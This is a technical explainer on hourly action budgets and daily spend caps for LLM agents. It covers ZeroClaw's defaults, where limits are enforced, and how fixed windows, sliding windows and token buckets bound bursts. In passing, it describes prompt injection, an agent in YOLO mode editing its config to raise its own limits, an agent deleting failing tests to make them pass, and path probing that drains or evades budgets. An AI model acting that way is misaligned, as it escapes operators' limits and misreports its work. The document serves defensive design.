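# Action budgets and spend caps for LLM agents: how hourly limits, daily cost limits and free reads work

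## What the limits count and where they are enforced

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses a tool call, sees the result and chooses again. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as reading a file, running a shell command or sending a message. People who let agents run unattended often set two limits on them. An action budget limits how many actions the agent can take in a given period. An action is a tool call that changes something, or any call that the system counts toward the budget. A spend cap limits how much the agent's model calls can cost in a given period. Version 0.1.7 of ZeroClaw, an open-source agent program that operators install on their own machines, had both, with defaults of 20 actions an hour and $5 a day.

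The two limits count different events, so an agent can reach one while using little of the other.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and tell the team what changed.

1. The program sends the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. This is a model call, and a commercial provider charges for it.
2. The model returns either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a request for one or more tool calls.
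3. The program checks each requested call against its rules, then runs it or refuses it.
4. The program adds the result, or an error message, to the conversation and goes back to step 1.

The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into operations on the folder. Model calls cost money and happen in step 1, so a spend cap does its counting there. An action budget counts in step 3, when the program runs the tool calls that affect the world.

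The separation isn't complete, because tool calls also raise the model bill. According to AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, an undated page of advice for people who build agents on Amazon's cloud, each tool call costs money twice, once for the outside service and once for the model tokens (the units of text by which providers price model use) used to process the result. The result stays in the conversation, so the operator pays for it again on every later model call. Suppose the first call sends 5,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000. Ten rounds then send 95,000 tokens, while a hundred rounds send 5.45 million, about 57 times as many. Programs can limit this growth by dropping old messages, but long loops still cost far more than short ones.

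One user message can trigger many model calls. ZeroClaw (2026), a configuration reference marked as last verified on February 21, 2026, gives a default of ten turns of the loop per user message, and each turn can contain several tool calls. The main agent can also start sub-agents to do part of its task. If the operator has given sub-agents their own loop, each gets up to ten turns by default. A main agent that starts one sub-agent on each of its ten turns can therefore make about 110 model calls from one message, counting those of its sub-agents. Sub-agents can't delegate further because ZeroClaw withholds the delegation tool from them. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, the security company Forcepoint puts the general figure at tens or hundreds of operations per request. The article gives no measurements and Forcepoint sells security products, but the ZeroClaw total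 is in the same range.

Errors multiply in the same way. A person who gets the same error three times usually stops and looks for the cause, but an agent has no built-in reason to stop. According to ZeroClaw's *The security model*, in a copy from June 2026, when the program blocks a tool call, the model receives the refusal as an error message and can retry, apologise or ask the user. If each round takes five seconds and the model keeps retrying, an uncapped loop makes 720 attempts in an hour. ZeroClaw suppresses duplicate calls within a turn and looks for identical outputs, which should catch the simplest loops but be less effective if the model rewords the command slightly each time. The ten-turn limit ends any one loop, but the next message allows another ten turns.

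### Four situations the limits are meant for

The runaway loop is the most ordinary of them. Forcepoint's researchers stress that a badly configured automation or a session left running too long is enough to cause one, without anyone intending harm.

An agent may also read a web page or an email containing instructions that an attacker wrote for the model, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Resource limiting*, from the documentation of another agent program, OpenParallax, gives both prompt injection and loops as reasons for the program's default cap of 30 actions a minute. That is 1,800 an hour, or 90 times ZeroClaw's allowance of 20. A cap that high can only interrupt a flood of calls. ZeroClaw's cap also restricts an agent working at a normal pace, which matters if the attacker needs only a few dozen actions.

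Anyone who steals the key, the secret string a provider uses to recognise a paying account, can call the model from any computer without going through the agent. The counters in the agent program don't include these calls, but the account is still charged for them. Forcepoint also warns that attackers obtain companies' credentials and run their own workloads at the companies' expense.

An agent may also pursue something its operator did not ask for, without an attacker or an obvious malfunction. For example, an agent told to make software tests pass might delete the tests that fail. The rules may allow every step, and the total may be small, so the agent may never reach either ceiling. In this case, an action budget mostly gives people time to review the agent's actions. At 20 actions an hour, someone who checks the log every hour has at most 20 new actions to read.

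### Three places to enforce a limit

The agent program itself is the natural place to enforce an action budget because it handles every tool call, including calls that never leave the machine, such as writing a file. ZeroClaw (2026) put its action counter there on February 13, 2026, about three hours after the commit that marked ZeroClaw's initial release.

The program also makes the model calls, so it can add up their cost if it knows the prices. Docker's *Budget*, an undated documentation page for Docker's agent program, describes caps on money, model tokens and working time, which apply only if the operator declares a budget. A model without a listed price adds nothing to the money total, although Docker shows a warning. Docker checks the caps only between turns, so a run can exceed a limit by whatever the current turn uses.

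A limit enforced here is weak because it is a line in a file on the operator's machine. One user who ran ZeroClaw for an internal team reported quickly hitting the 20-action default in normal operation and setting limits to something like 10,000 as a workaround. ZeroClaw also offers a YOLO mode, which it describes as "one config preset that disables the guardrails". The sample configuration for that mode in the June 2026 manual allows 1,000 actions an hour.

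The security of an in-program limit depends on whether the agent has permission to change it. By default, ZeroClaw confines the agent to a workspace folder, and the configuration file that sets the limits is outside that folder. YOLO mode removes the confinement, so an agent in that mode could edit the file to raise its own limits. The new limits would apply the next time the program started.

A gateway avoids that problem. It is a server between the agent and the model provider that can count, price and refuse requests. (ZeroClaw's setting of the same name concerns the port on which the program receives messages.) AWS advises operators to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop, so that manipulated prompts can't make the agent exceed its budget. It recommends its own gateway product for this. That is a reason to discount its choice of product, but not really its argument, because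 text that misleads the model has no effect on a counter that runs on another machine and doesn't use the model.

A gateway can count only what passes through it. It can meter several agents together, and it can cap tool calls if the operator routes them through it. Shell commands on the agent's machine bypass it. Model calls sent straight to the provider do too, so the limit holds only if the agent has no provider key of its own. Whoever administers the gateway can switch the limit off. In a company, that may well be someone other than the person running the agent. On a home machine, it is usually the same person, and the gateway may run on the same computer as the agent, which removes much of the advantage of using one.

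The model provider is the last place where a limit can be enforced. It receives every model call made with the account's keys, and it knows the price because it bills for them. If someone steals the provider key, only a limit at the provider still counts the thief's calls. The provider knows much less about actions. It receives the model's request for a tool call, but the agent program decides whether to run it, and the provider can't directly observe the effect. It also can't easily tell two agents apart if they share a key. Forcepoint recommends separate budgets for individual keys, users and teams, which makes most sense at the gateway or the provider. Where a provider offers a spend limit, the account's owner can normally raise or remove it, but the agent can't unless it has access to the account's settings.

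An operator who wants both an action limit and a spending cap will probably need to enforce the action limit in the agent program and the spending cap at a gateway or the provider.

### What 20 actions an hour and $5 a day mean

ZeroClaw 0.1.7 has two settings, `max_actions_per_hour`, which defaults to 20, and `max_cost_per_day_cents`, which defaults to 500. The reference dated February 21 lists the same values. ZeroClaw's *RuntimeProfileConfig*, code documentation from June 2026, keeps both settings but lists no defaults, so these values are confirmed only for early 2026. ZeroClaw's sample configurations use other values as examples, including 30, 100 and 200 actions an hour, but these are not defaults.

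A limit of 20 actions an hour means that the program runs at most 20 tool calls that count toward the limit in an hour, even if the model outputs more. How the program measures the hour depends on whether it uses fixed windows, sliding windows or token buckets. The limit allows 480 actions a day. Each call counts as one action regardless of its size, so renaming one file uses as much of the limit as a command that changes a thousand files. Model calls don't count, so an agent that has used up its actions can keep calling the model and spending money.

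A daily cost limit of $5 means that model calls should cost no more than that per day, or about $150 over 30 days. The limit doesn't count any other spending. If an agent uses a booking tool to buy a $400 plane ticket, the purchase counts as one action and perhaps a few cents of model use, so the agent stays within both its hourly action limit and its daily cost limit.

The evidence is also better for the action limit than for the spend cap. An April 2026 copy of ZeroClaw's *Security Architecture* includes the code that counts actions and compares the count with the maximum. It lists the daily cost limit as a field beside the action limit but includes no code that applies it. The June documentation, however, describes both as budgets that the security policy enforces. Version 0.1.7 also has a separate cost tracker that the operator has to switch on. Its limits are $10 a day and $100 a month.

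Comparing the two limits gives a rough idea of which one an agent will reach first. An agent that used all 480 actions in a day would have about one cent of model use for each. One that worked only eight hours a day would have 160 actions, with about three cents for each. An agent that runs on an expensive model, or reads a great deal before it acts, will reach the cost limit first. An agent that makes many small changes in a short burst will reach the action limit first, possibly within a few minutes and at very little cost.

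### Throughput limits and permissions

Providers also limit how many requests or model tokens an account can use in a short period. These throughput limits protect the provider's capacity and share it among customers, but they do little to keep spending within a customer's budget. A limit of 50 requests a minute still allows 72,000 requests a day, which would cost $720 at one cent each.

When an account goes over such a limit, the provider typically returns error code 429, "Too Many Requests", and the client usually waits and tries again. According to ZeroClaw's June manual, the operator can also list extra keys from the same account class, and the program rotates through them whenever it receives a 429. Rotating keys is reasonable for a limit on throughput, but it would defeat a spend cap, which has to keep refusing calls until the period ends or a person decides otherwise.

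Permissions determine what an agent may do at all. ZeroClaw has three levels of autonomy. At the read-only level, the agent can observe but can't write or execute commands. At the supervised level, the default, it can run low-risk operations, needs the operator's approval for medium-risk ones and can't run high-risk ones. The full level removes the approval step. Lists of allowed commands and forbidden paths add further rules.

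A limit on quantity depends on earlier calls, so the program can run a harmless command 20 times and refuse it the twenty-first. Permissions apply regardless of what came before, and the program refuses a forbidden command the first time. ZeroClaw 0.1.7 kept both kinds of rule in one section of the configuration file. By June 2026, ZeroClaw had moved permissions into "risk profiles" and budgets into "runtime profiles", and an operator can now combine any risk profile with any runtime profile.

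Permissions and budgets are poor substitutes for each other. A read-only agent changes nothing, so it never uses any of an action budget that counts only changes, but it can still spend $5 a day on reading and thinking. An agent on the sample YOLO configuration can run any shell command its user account allows, and the budget only limits it to 1,000 commands an hour.

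## Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

The same line in a configuration file, such as a limit of 20 actions an hour, can be enforced in at least three ways. A fixed window counts the actions since the last full hour, and a sliding window counts those in the 60 minutes before each new call. A token bucket hands out permits at a steady 20 an hour and lets the agent save some up. These methods differ most when an agent does a lot at once, which is also when the limit matters most. With a fixed window, an agent can take 40 actions in two minutes, 20 just before the hour and 20 just after, while a sliding window would allow only 20.

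Engineers developed these methods for rate limiting on computer networks and websites. Each method has stored state, a rule for updating it and a test that runs before every call. In the formulas below, N is the number of calls allowed, W is the length of the window, and L is the length of any period one wants a guarantee about. The running example uses N = 20 and W = 60 minutes.

### Fixed windows

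The program stores a count and the time the current window began. When a new window begins, it resets the count to zero. It admits a call if the count is below N, then adds one to the count. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) gives pseudocode that finds the current window by dividing the time by W and rounding down, so hourly windows start on the hour.

To find the worst case, lay the windows end to end and ask how many of them a stretch of length L can touch. Even a very short stretch can straddle a boundary and touch two. In general it can touch ⌈L/W⌉ + 1 windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and each window can contribute N calls:

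most calls in L = N × (⌈L/W⌉ + 1)

Under a fixed window, an agent limited to 20 calls an hour can make 20 at 12:59 and, once the count resets, 20 more at 13:00. It has then made 40 calls in two minutes without the counter going above 20. A 61-minute period can overlap three windows, which allows 60 calls. Over 24 hours the maximum is 500 calls instead of the expected 480, so the error matters much less over long periods. *Fixed window, sliding window, or token bucket?* (atharva, 2026), a guide to the firewall of the web platform Appwrite, also warns that clients can send twice the limit around a boundary.

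The boundary burst also affects anyone who relies on the limit to keep the log readable. An operator who checks the log at half past every hour could find 40 new actions at 13:30, all of them within the limit.

Some programs open the window at the first call rather than on the hour. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to a Python library called limits, describes a limit of 10 a minute in which a first request at 00:00:45 opens a window that runs until 00:01:45. With a limit of 20 calls per window, this only reduces the largest burst from 40 calls to 39. The first call has to come at the start of the window, but the other 19 can wait until the end, and the next 20 can follow as soon as the window expires. The boundary is harder for an outsider to predict, but an agent that can choose when to make its first call can also choose where the boundary falls.

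### Exact sliding windows

To enforce a sliding window limit of N calls per period W, the program keeps a list of timestamps for the calls it admits. Before each new call, it deletes timestamps older than W. If fewer than N remain, it admits the call and adds the current time to the list.

ai-tool-guard's *Rate Limiting*, the undated documentation of a library that wraps an agent's tools, describes this procedure and gives an example with a one-minute window. A call made at 59 seconds doesn't disappear when the clock reaches 60. It stops counting at 119 seconds. The limits library has an equivalent test that looks at only one entry, the Nth most recent. If that entry doesn't exist or is at least W old, the call can go ahead.

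The worst case follows almost directly from the test. No stretch of length W can contain more than N calls, because the last of them would have failed. A longer stretch divides into ⌈L/W⌉ pieces, each no longer than W:

most calls in L = N × ⌈L/W⌉

A sliding window with a limit of 20 calls an hour allows at most 20 calls in any two minutes, 20 in any hour and 480 in any day. If an agent makes 20 calls at 12:59, it can't make another until 13:59. A call stops counting when it is exactly 60 minutes old, so "any hour" includes only one of its endpoints.

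The list should contain only admitted calls, as it does in Guan's pseudocode. If the program also logged refused calls, an agent that retried every few seconds would fill the list with its own failed attempts and stay locked out for as long as it kept trying. That might suit an operator who wants runaway agents to stop, but the limit would no longer be 20 actions an hour.

The usual objection to keeping a list of requests is the memory it takes. Guan counts 8 bytes for each logged request, compared with 16 bytes in total for a fixed window's count and start time. With a million users and a limit of 100 requests each, the lists take 800 MB and the counters take 16 MB. For one agent with a limit of 20, the list takes 160 bytes. Memory is a real consideration for a company that meters millions of customers, but it isn't a reason for a program on one person's computer to accept the boundary burst.

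### Approximating a sliding window with two counters

Large services often want most of the benefit of a sliding window without the list. They keep two fixed-window counts, one for the current window and one for the window before it. If a fraction f of the current window has elapsed, they estimate the number of calls in the last W as:

estimate = previous count × (1 − f) + current count

The program allows a call if the estimate, including that call, is at most N. When a window ends, its count becomes the previous count and a new count starts from zero.

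*How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, a June 2017 post by Desgats for the network company Cloudflare, gives an example with a limit of 50 requests a minute. A client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one. Three quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimated number of requests in those 60 seconds is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, and one more request would take the client over the limit.

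The formula assumes that the client spread its calls evenly over the previous window, so that three quarters of the 42 fall in the last 60 seconds. If the calls were spread unevenly, the estimate can be too high or too low.

If the agent makes 20 calls at 12:59, the estimate at 13:00 is 20, so the program admits no calls, which prevents the boundary burst. But the estimate then falls by one every three minutes, as if the 20 calls had been spread evenly between 12:00 and 13:00. The program therefore admits one call every three minutes from 13:03, for a total of 19 by 13:57. At 13:58 the original 20 calls are still less than an hour old, so the agent has made 39 calls in 59 minutes.

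Suppose the agent makes its 20 calls at 12:01 instead. By 13:02 they are all more than an hour old, so an exact window would be empty. The estimate is still 19.3, so the program refuses the next call. At 13:30 the estimate still includes ten calls that are too old to count.

The result also depends on how the test rounds and compares the estimate. The limits library, which added this method in version 4.1, rounds the estimate down and admits a call if the result is below N. A few seconds after 13:00, the estimate of 19.9 rounds down to 19, so a call goes through. Under that rule, the agent gets its twentieth extra call just after 13:57, for a total of 40 within the hour. Under the stricter rule, an agent in constant use gets only 19 calls per clock hour, because any calls in the previous hour keep the estimate above the current count until the hour ends.

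Desgats tested the approximation on 400 million requests from 270,000 sources and found that it wrongly allowed or limited 0.003% of the requests. The estimated rate differed from the real rate by 6% on average. The method let through three sources that were over the limit, all by less than 15%, and blocked none that were under it. This is good evidence that the approximation works for web traffic. I expect it to do worse for agents, such as the one in the example that went 95% over its limit, because they tend to make several tool calls at once and then wait for the model or a person, and because a limit of 20 leaves little room for errors to average out.

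That expectation needs a measurement to back it, though, and the worst case doesn't show how often it would happen.

### Token buckets

A token bucket holds permits. The program stores the number of permits left and the time it last updated that number. Before each call, it adds permits at a rate r for the time since that update, keeping the total at or below the bucket's capacity b. If at least one permit is left, the program removes one and admits the call. The permits are the "tokens" in the name, and are unrelated to the model tokens that providers charge for.

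The bound is easy to derive. At the start of any stretch the bucket holds at most b permits. During the stretch at most r × L more arrive, and every call uses one:

most calls in L = b + rL

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, proves the same bound for packets of data on a network.

The obvious way to translate "20 an hour" into a token bucket is to let it hold 20 permits and add one every three minutes. If the bucket is full at 12:59, an agent can make 20 calls then and another every three minutes from 13:02. It will have made 39 calls by 13:56 and can make the fortieth at 13:59, exactly an hour after the burst. Like a fixed window, this bucket can admit about twice the limit in an hour, but it can't admit that many calls in two minutes.

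Operators can easily end up with this configuration by accident. In Appwrite's firewall, for example, the bucket size defaults to the request limit if left unset. To guarantee at most 20 calls in every hour, the capacity and the hourly refill must add up to no more than 20. A bucket of 5 that refills at 15 an hour meets this limit, but the agent can then average at most 15 calls an hour over the long run. Under the same limit, each call added to the bucket's capacity lowers that maximum average by one call an hour.

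A program can also take more than one permit for an expensive call, so a bucket can limit spending as well as the number of actions. A full $5 bucket that refills at $5 a day allows up to $10 of spending in 24 hours. A $5 daily cap that resets at midnight is a fixed window, and it also allows up to $10 in 24 hours, because an agent can spend $5 just before the reset and $5 just after.

Token buckets come from network engineering. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *General Characterization Parameters for Integrated Service Network Elements*, an internet standard, describe a flow of traffic by its rate r and bucket depth b, measured in bytes. The leaky bucket is the mirror image. Each call pours some water in, the water drains at a steady rate, and the program refuses a call that would make the bucket overflow. With matching settings it admits exactly the same calls. (Engineers also use the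 name for a queue that releases calls at a constant rate, which allows no bursts at all.)

The generic cell rate algorithm, which engineers used for regulating traffic on telephone-company networks, gets the same result by storing only one time. This is the theoretical arrival time, when the next call would be due if calls came at regular intervals. A call can come early by up to a set tolerance, and each admitted call moves the due time forward by one interval. For a bucket of 20 refilled at 20 an hour, the interval is 3 minutes and the tolerance is 57 minutes. Twenty calls at 12:59 move the due time to 13:59, so the next call can come 57 minutes earlier, at 13:02.

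### After a burst

The table applies each method to a limit of 20 actions an hour. Windows start on the hour, the two-counter method uses its stricter test, and the token bucket holds 20 tokens and refills at 20 an hour.

| Method | What the program stores | Most calls in 2 minutes | Most calls in 60 minutes | Most calls in 24 hours | Next call after 20 at 12:59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | one count, one time | 40 | 40 | 500 | 13:00, then 20 at once |
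| Exact sliding window | up to 20 times | 20 | 20 | 480 | 13:59, then 20 at once |
| Two counters | two counts, one time | 20 | 39 | 476 | 13:03, then one every 3 minutes |
| Token bucket | permits left, one time | 20 | about 40 | about 500 | 13:02, then one every 3 minutes |

Under a fixed window, the wait depends on when the agent uses up its allowance. If the window resets on the hour, an agent that runs out at 12:59 waits one minute, and one that runs out at 12:01 waits 59. Under an exact sliding window, an agent that uses its whole allowance in a burst always waits the full hour, but calls spread over the hour become available again at the pace the agent made them.

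Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use for encryption, used week-long windows for most of its limits. In *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates*, Frank (2025) explains that customers could use up a limit in moments by repeating the same request, and then couldn't get a certificate for days. In early 2022 the engineers changed one limit so that customers earned requests back gradually, which cut the wait to about 1.4 days. They later moved to the generic cell rate algorithm. Frank notes that the new system is more permissive, issuing certificates that the old one would have delayed, as expected from the b + rL bound.

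Let's Encrypt's customers mostly wanted something legitimate and had a badly configured program, so it made sense to let them continue slowly. An operator might prefer that an agent stop for a while. If an agent has just made 20 changes in ten seconds, an hour without any more gives someone time to notice, while a token bucket would let it make another change every three minutes all night. But if an agent does useful work in bursts, continuing slowly is much less disruptive than an hour of refusals. The exact window seems the better default when the budget is meant to protect against a malfunction, and the token bucket when it is meant to set a pace.

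When a call would exceed the limit, ai-tool-guard can either reject it or hold it in a queue, depending on the operator's choice. A rejection includes the time until the oldest call leaves the window, but the model may simply retry. A queue pauses the call without involving the model, but according to ai-tool-guard's documentation, queued calls can wait indefinitely unless the caller sets a timeout.

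### "Sliding windows" that reset

A product's description isn't always a reliable guide to which of these methods it uses. Version 0.24.0 of ironclaw, a personal AI assistant, limits how often each user can call each tool. Its developers describe the method as a "simplified sliding window counter", but it is a fixed window that opens at the first call. They add in the same description that the counters reset when the window expires. The code stores a start time and a count, and the first check after 3,600 seconds have passed sets the count to zero and starts a new window. With a limit of 20 calls an hour, this method would allow 39 calls in two minutes if nothing else restrained it.

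ractogateway, a library for metering model use, has an even more confusing description. Its developers introduce a "token-bucket rate limiter" and then describe a "sliding 1-minute window". The code keeps a separate counter for every clock minute, so it is neither. In their example, which allows 5,000 model tokens a minute, a user could spend 10,000 in a few seconds on either side of a full minute. The developers do mention a small race at the boundary between two minutes and consider it acceptable. They don't mention that the allowance doubles there.

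Other descriptions match the code. zeptoclaw 0.8.0, another assistant, calls its limiter a sliding window, and the limiter does keep a list of times for each IP address. enact_security, a library of safety rules for agents, resets its hourly action counter after 3,600 seconds and is described as doing only that. Its default limit is 1,000 actions an hour, so an agent could take up to 2,000 in a short burst around a reset.

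Even where "sliding" is accurate, it can mean the approximation rather than an exact window. Kong's *Enterprise Rate Limiting Library*, which documents an old version (2.1) of its gateway, uses the term for a method that smooths the rate with earlier counts. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, an undated page about its AI gateway, describes a choice between fixed and sliding limits and defines sliding as no more than x requests in the last ten minutes. Only an exact window always guarantees that, and the definition doesn't show whether the gateway keeps the list of requests an exact window needs.

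An operator can often find out which method a limiter uses without reading its code. With the limit set to two calls a minute, the operator makes one call at 0 seconds, starting on a full minute, and one at 50, then tries two more at 65. A counter that resets each minute admits both. An exact sliding window admits one, because the call at 50 seconds still counts, and the strict two-counter method admits neither. A token bucket of two also admits one, so distinguishing it from an exact window takes a second test, with two calls at 0 seconds and a third at 35. The bucket admits the third call because it has regained a permit by then, but the exact window is still full and rejects it.

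### Adding a short window to a long one

An exact hourly window limits the total number of actions but not their speed. An agent allowed to delete 20 files an hour can delete all 20 in the first few seconds, before anyone has a chance to intervene, and then be locked out for the rest of the hour.

The usual way to limit bursts is to add a second, shorter limit. Each call must satisfy both limits, so the maximum number of calls in any period is the smaller of the two limits' maximums for that period. If an operator adds an exact limit of 2 calls a minute to an exact limit of 20 an hour, an agent that makes two calls each minute from 12:00 reaches the hourly limit at 12:09. The hourly total is unchanged, but someone watching has nine minutes to stop the agent instead of a few seconds.

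Network engineers have paired token buckets with a limit on peak rate for decades. Shenker and Wroclawski's description of a traffic flow includes a peak rate alongside the average rate and the bucket depth. iproute2's *TC* (2001), a manual for Linux's traffic-control tools, describes a peak rate, implemented as a second filter, for cases where sending a burst at full speed isn't acceptable. The networking textbook combines a small bucket that refills once a millisecond with a larger one that holds six packets' worth of tokens and regains one packet's worth every five milliseconds. A sender can send at most seven packets in the first 5.5 milliseconds, and then must slow to one every five.

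Services for agents use the same arrangement. Vaam's *Rate limits*, an undated page about a server that gives chat assistants access to tools, lists sliding limits of 10 a minute and 200 an hour on tools that change data. An assistant that makes changes as fast as these limits allow uses up its hourly allowance in about 19 minutes. PyrateLimiter, a Python library that uses an exact list by default, also accepts several rates at once, and its example combines 5 a second with 1,000 an hour.

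The limits library recommends adding a limit with a short window to reduce the bursts that fixed windows allow. This helps, but an agent can still make up to twice the hourly limit within an hour unless the hourly limit uses a different method. With fixed windows of 2 calls a minute and 20 an hour, an agent can make two calls in each of the last ten minutes before 13:00 and two in each of the first ten minutes after it, which is 40 calls in about 18 minutes. A test in ironclaw's code uses sample values of 20 a minute and 200 an hour for tools that write, and the same pattern with those limits gives 399 calls in roughly 20 minutes.

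A program with two limits must also avoid counting a call against one limit when it is blocked by the other. ironclaw checks both counts before it adds to either. If it added to the hourly count first, an agent that kept hitting the minute limit would use up its hourly allowance on blocked calls.

Guan's version for shared servers has a minimum interval between any two calls, which is simpler than a short window. At 30 seconds, 20 calls take at least nine and a half minutes. But a model often requests several tool calls in one turn, and a minimum interval refuses or delays every call after the first, even if the agent has been idle for hours. A limit of 5 a minute would let a small batch through and still spread 20 calls over three minutes. That is enough time to interrupt the agent only if somebody is already watching or an alert goes off at the first refusal.

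## How an agent program enforces an hourly action budget

ZeroClaw counts actions over an exact sliding window, so an agent with the default settings should get at most 20 in any 60 minutes. The limit's practical effect depends on details that aren't in the configuration file, such as whether a refused attempt counts toward the budget and which part of the program runs the check.

### One call through ZeroClaw's counter

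The commit *security* added an action counter to ZeroClaw in February 2026, in a few dozen lines of code. The program keeps a list of when each recent action happened. It reads the time from a clock that only runs forward, so changing the computer's date doesn't free up any budget.

Suppose an agent takes its first action at 12:20 and has taken 19 by 12:56. At 13:00 the model asks to save a note in the agent's long-term memory. In the code from early 2026, a call that goes through the general check for actions takes these steps:

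1. The program checks the autonomy level. If the agent is read-only, the program refuses the call here and leaves the list alone.
2. It locks the list, so that no other call can read or change it.
3. It deletes every entry that is at least 60 minutes old.
4. It adds the current time.
5. It counts the entries, which now number 20, and releases the lock.
6. It compares the count with the limit. Since 20 is not more than 20, the call goes ahead.

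If the model tries to save another note at 13:01, the count is 21 and the program refuses. The program adds this attempt to the list before testing it, so the attempt counts even though it was refused. When the entry from 12:20 expires at 13:20, the agent doesn't get an action back, because the 13:01 entry has taken the free place.

As written, step 3 would also leave an agent on Windows with no working hourly limit for the first hour after a reboot. The program finds the cutoff by subtracting an hour from the current time. If the clock can't represent a time that far back, the code uses the current time as the cutoff, which deletes every earlier entry. On Windows, this clock normally starts near zero when the computer boots.

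### When refused attempts count

Recording each attempt before testing it against the limit greatly affects an agent that keeps retrying. Suppose the agent takes 20 actions at 12:59 and then retries at regular intervals. Those 20 entries expire at 13:59, but the list now holds the retries.

| Time between retries | Entries at 13:59, including the new attempt | Result at 13:59 | Pause needed before one action can pass |
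|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 720 | refused | 58 minutes 25 seconds |
| 1 minute | 60 | refused | 41 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 30 | refused | 22 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 20 | allowed | 3 minutes |

An agent that retries every two minutes always has 30 entries in its list, so it stays locked out for as long as it keeps retrying at that rate. If it retries every three minutes, the list holds exactly 20 entries and every attempt gets through. Even at intervals of 2 minutes 59 seconds, the list holds 21 entries and every attempt is blocked.

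The last column follows from the test. A new attempt passes when at most 19 earlier entries remain, so the twentieth most recent entry has to expire first. If the agent retries every *d* minutes, that entry is 19*d* minutes old at the last attempt, so the agent has to pause for 60 − 19*d* minutes.

The lockout helps against a runaway loop, but it also blocks an agent that is only waiting to act again. An agent that retries every two minutes does no work all night, and its operator may have trouble seeing why, since the agent has performed no actions for hours.

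ZeroClaw also has a second check, which deletes old entries and counts the rest without adding one. A tool can call this check first and return an error if the list already holds 20 entries, as the shell tool does in the early 2026 code. Version 0.6.9 combines both checks in shared code that first counts without recording and then, if there is room, records the call and checks the limit again. Ordinary refusals therefore leave no entry, so an agent that used its 20 actions at 12:59 and retries every two minutes gets through at 13:59.

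In the early 2026 code, whether a refused call counted toward the hourly limit depended on which tool the model had called. Tools that shared a security policy also shared one list of recorded calls. If the model kept retrying a tool that recorded its refusals, those entries could block the shell tool too, even though the shell tool checked the count before recording a call.

### Calls that run at the same time

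ZeroClaw runs independent tool calls from the same turn concurrently by default if none needs approval, according to its February 2026 configuration reference.

Suppose the list holds 18 entries and the model requests five actions at once. If each call counted the entries and recorded itself in two unprotected steps, all five could count 18, pass the check and run, bringing the total to 23 actions. A batch of *k* simultaneous calls could exceed the limit by up to *k* − 1.

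The lock prevents this by making each call finish deleting, recording and counting before the next call can start. The five calls get the counts 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23, so the program runs two and refuses three.

The lock doesn't control which calls get the remaining places in the hourly budget. If the model asks in one turn to copy a file and delete the original, and only one place is left, the program could run the deletion and refuse the copy. A count-based limit will occasionally let only part of a batch run. The program could avoid this by reserving places for the whole batch before starting any of it, but it would have to treat the calls as a group.

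The shared code in version 0.6.9 takes the lock twice, once to count entries and once to record a new one. Calls on separate threads can therefore all pass the first check before any of them records an entry. The limit still holds because the program checks the count again after recording. For example, if the limit is 20 and there are already 19 entries, five such calls get counts of 20 to 24, so one runs and the other four fail. The failed calls still leave entries, which take up four of the agent's 20 places for the next hour.

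A tool that ignored the result of the second check would lose this protection. *ZeroClaw*, a case study by programmers who reorganised these checks, includes a sketch of the older code in which a tool tests the limit, records the call and continues without checking what recording returned. The sketch is simplified and may not match any real tool, but it shows how easy it is to make this mistake when many tools each have their own copy of the check.

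### Where the check sits

The case study found nearly identical rate-limit checks in 17 tool files, in a program of about 130,000 lines. A comment in the 0.6.9 code gives a higher figure, about 50 places in about 30 files. The two counts may cover different things or date from different times. Either way, the limit depended on the author of every new tool remembering to add the check.

ZeroClaw's file-reading tool did not enforce the action budget at first. *Commit graph*, a page of the project's change history, lists a fix from February 16, 2026, three days after the counter was added. An operator who set a limit of 20 during those days could not tell from the configuration file that the limit did not apply to file reads.

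The programmers used a wrapper, a piece of code that surrounds a tool and is called in the same way. The wrapper checks the budget before each call and passes the call to the tool only if enough budget remains. This makes each tool 12 to 18 lines shorter, and a fix to the wrapper applies to every tool that uses it.

The *ZeroClaw* case study describes the rate-limit logic as reduced from 17 places to one, but the study's own list of proposed changes shows that this work was incomplete. The programmers had split it into eight proposals. ZeroClaw's maintainers had accepted only the first, for the shell tool, and the other seven were still open.

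A tool that kept its old check inside the new wrapper would record each call twice and use up its budget of 20 after ten actions.

A program can also check every call in one central place. *Claw-Code-Parity*, a companion case study, describes an agent program in which a single component receives all tool calls and passes each to the right code. One wrapper around that component covers every tool, including tools added later. ironclaw 0.24.0 similarly applies the limit to its built-in tools in the agent loop, just before a tool runs.

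Central placement is the safer default, because the budget then applies to every new tool unless a programmer deliberately exempts it. The drawback is that the central code has little information about each tool, so it can't easily distinguish a request that will change something from one that the tool will reject as malformed.

### Charging before or after validation

A tool usually validates a request before acting on it, for example by checking that the agent may use the requested path. The program can count the request against the action budget before or after validation, and ZeroClaw's developers have had security reasons for each order.

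The file-reading tool originally recorded a call only after it had resolved the path to a real location on disk, which fails with an error if the file doesn't exist, and checked the file's size. An attacker who controlled the model's requests could try one path after another and learn from the errors which files existed, without using any budget. About nine hours after making the tool enforce the budget, the developers moved the charge ahead of these steps. Every request that passes the basic path check now uses one action, so an attacker can test at most 20 paths an hour.

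By contrast, the tool that runs scheduled jobs charges the budget after validation. According to the case study, the tool's developers chose this order deliberately so that an attacker who probes for paths can't drain the budget. The tool for Google's office programs also charges only once a request has passed every check. The programmers left the scheduled-job tool as it was and counted both cases among the exceptions that a common wrapper shouldn't include.

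Charging early limits how much an attacker can learn from errors, but lets a flood of invalid requests use up the budget for legitimate work. Charging late does the reverse. For a tool whose errors reveal information, charging early seems right, since a blocked agent is a nuisance but a leak can't be undone. For other tools, charging late keeps the budgeted number of actions closer to the number the agent actually performs. A separate limit on failed requests would protect against both attacks but add another setting.

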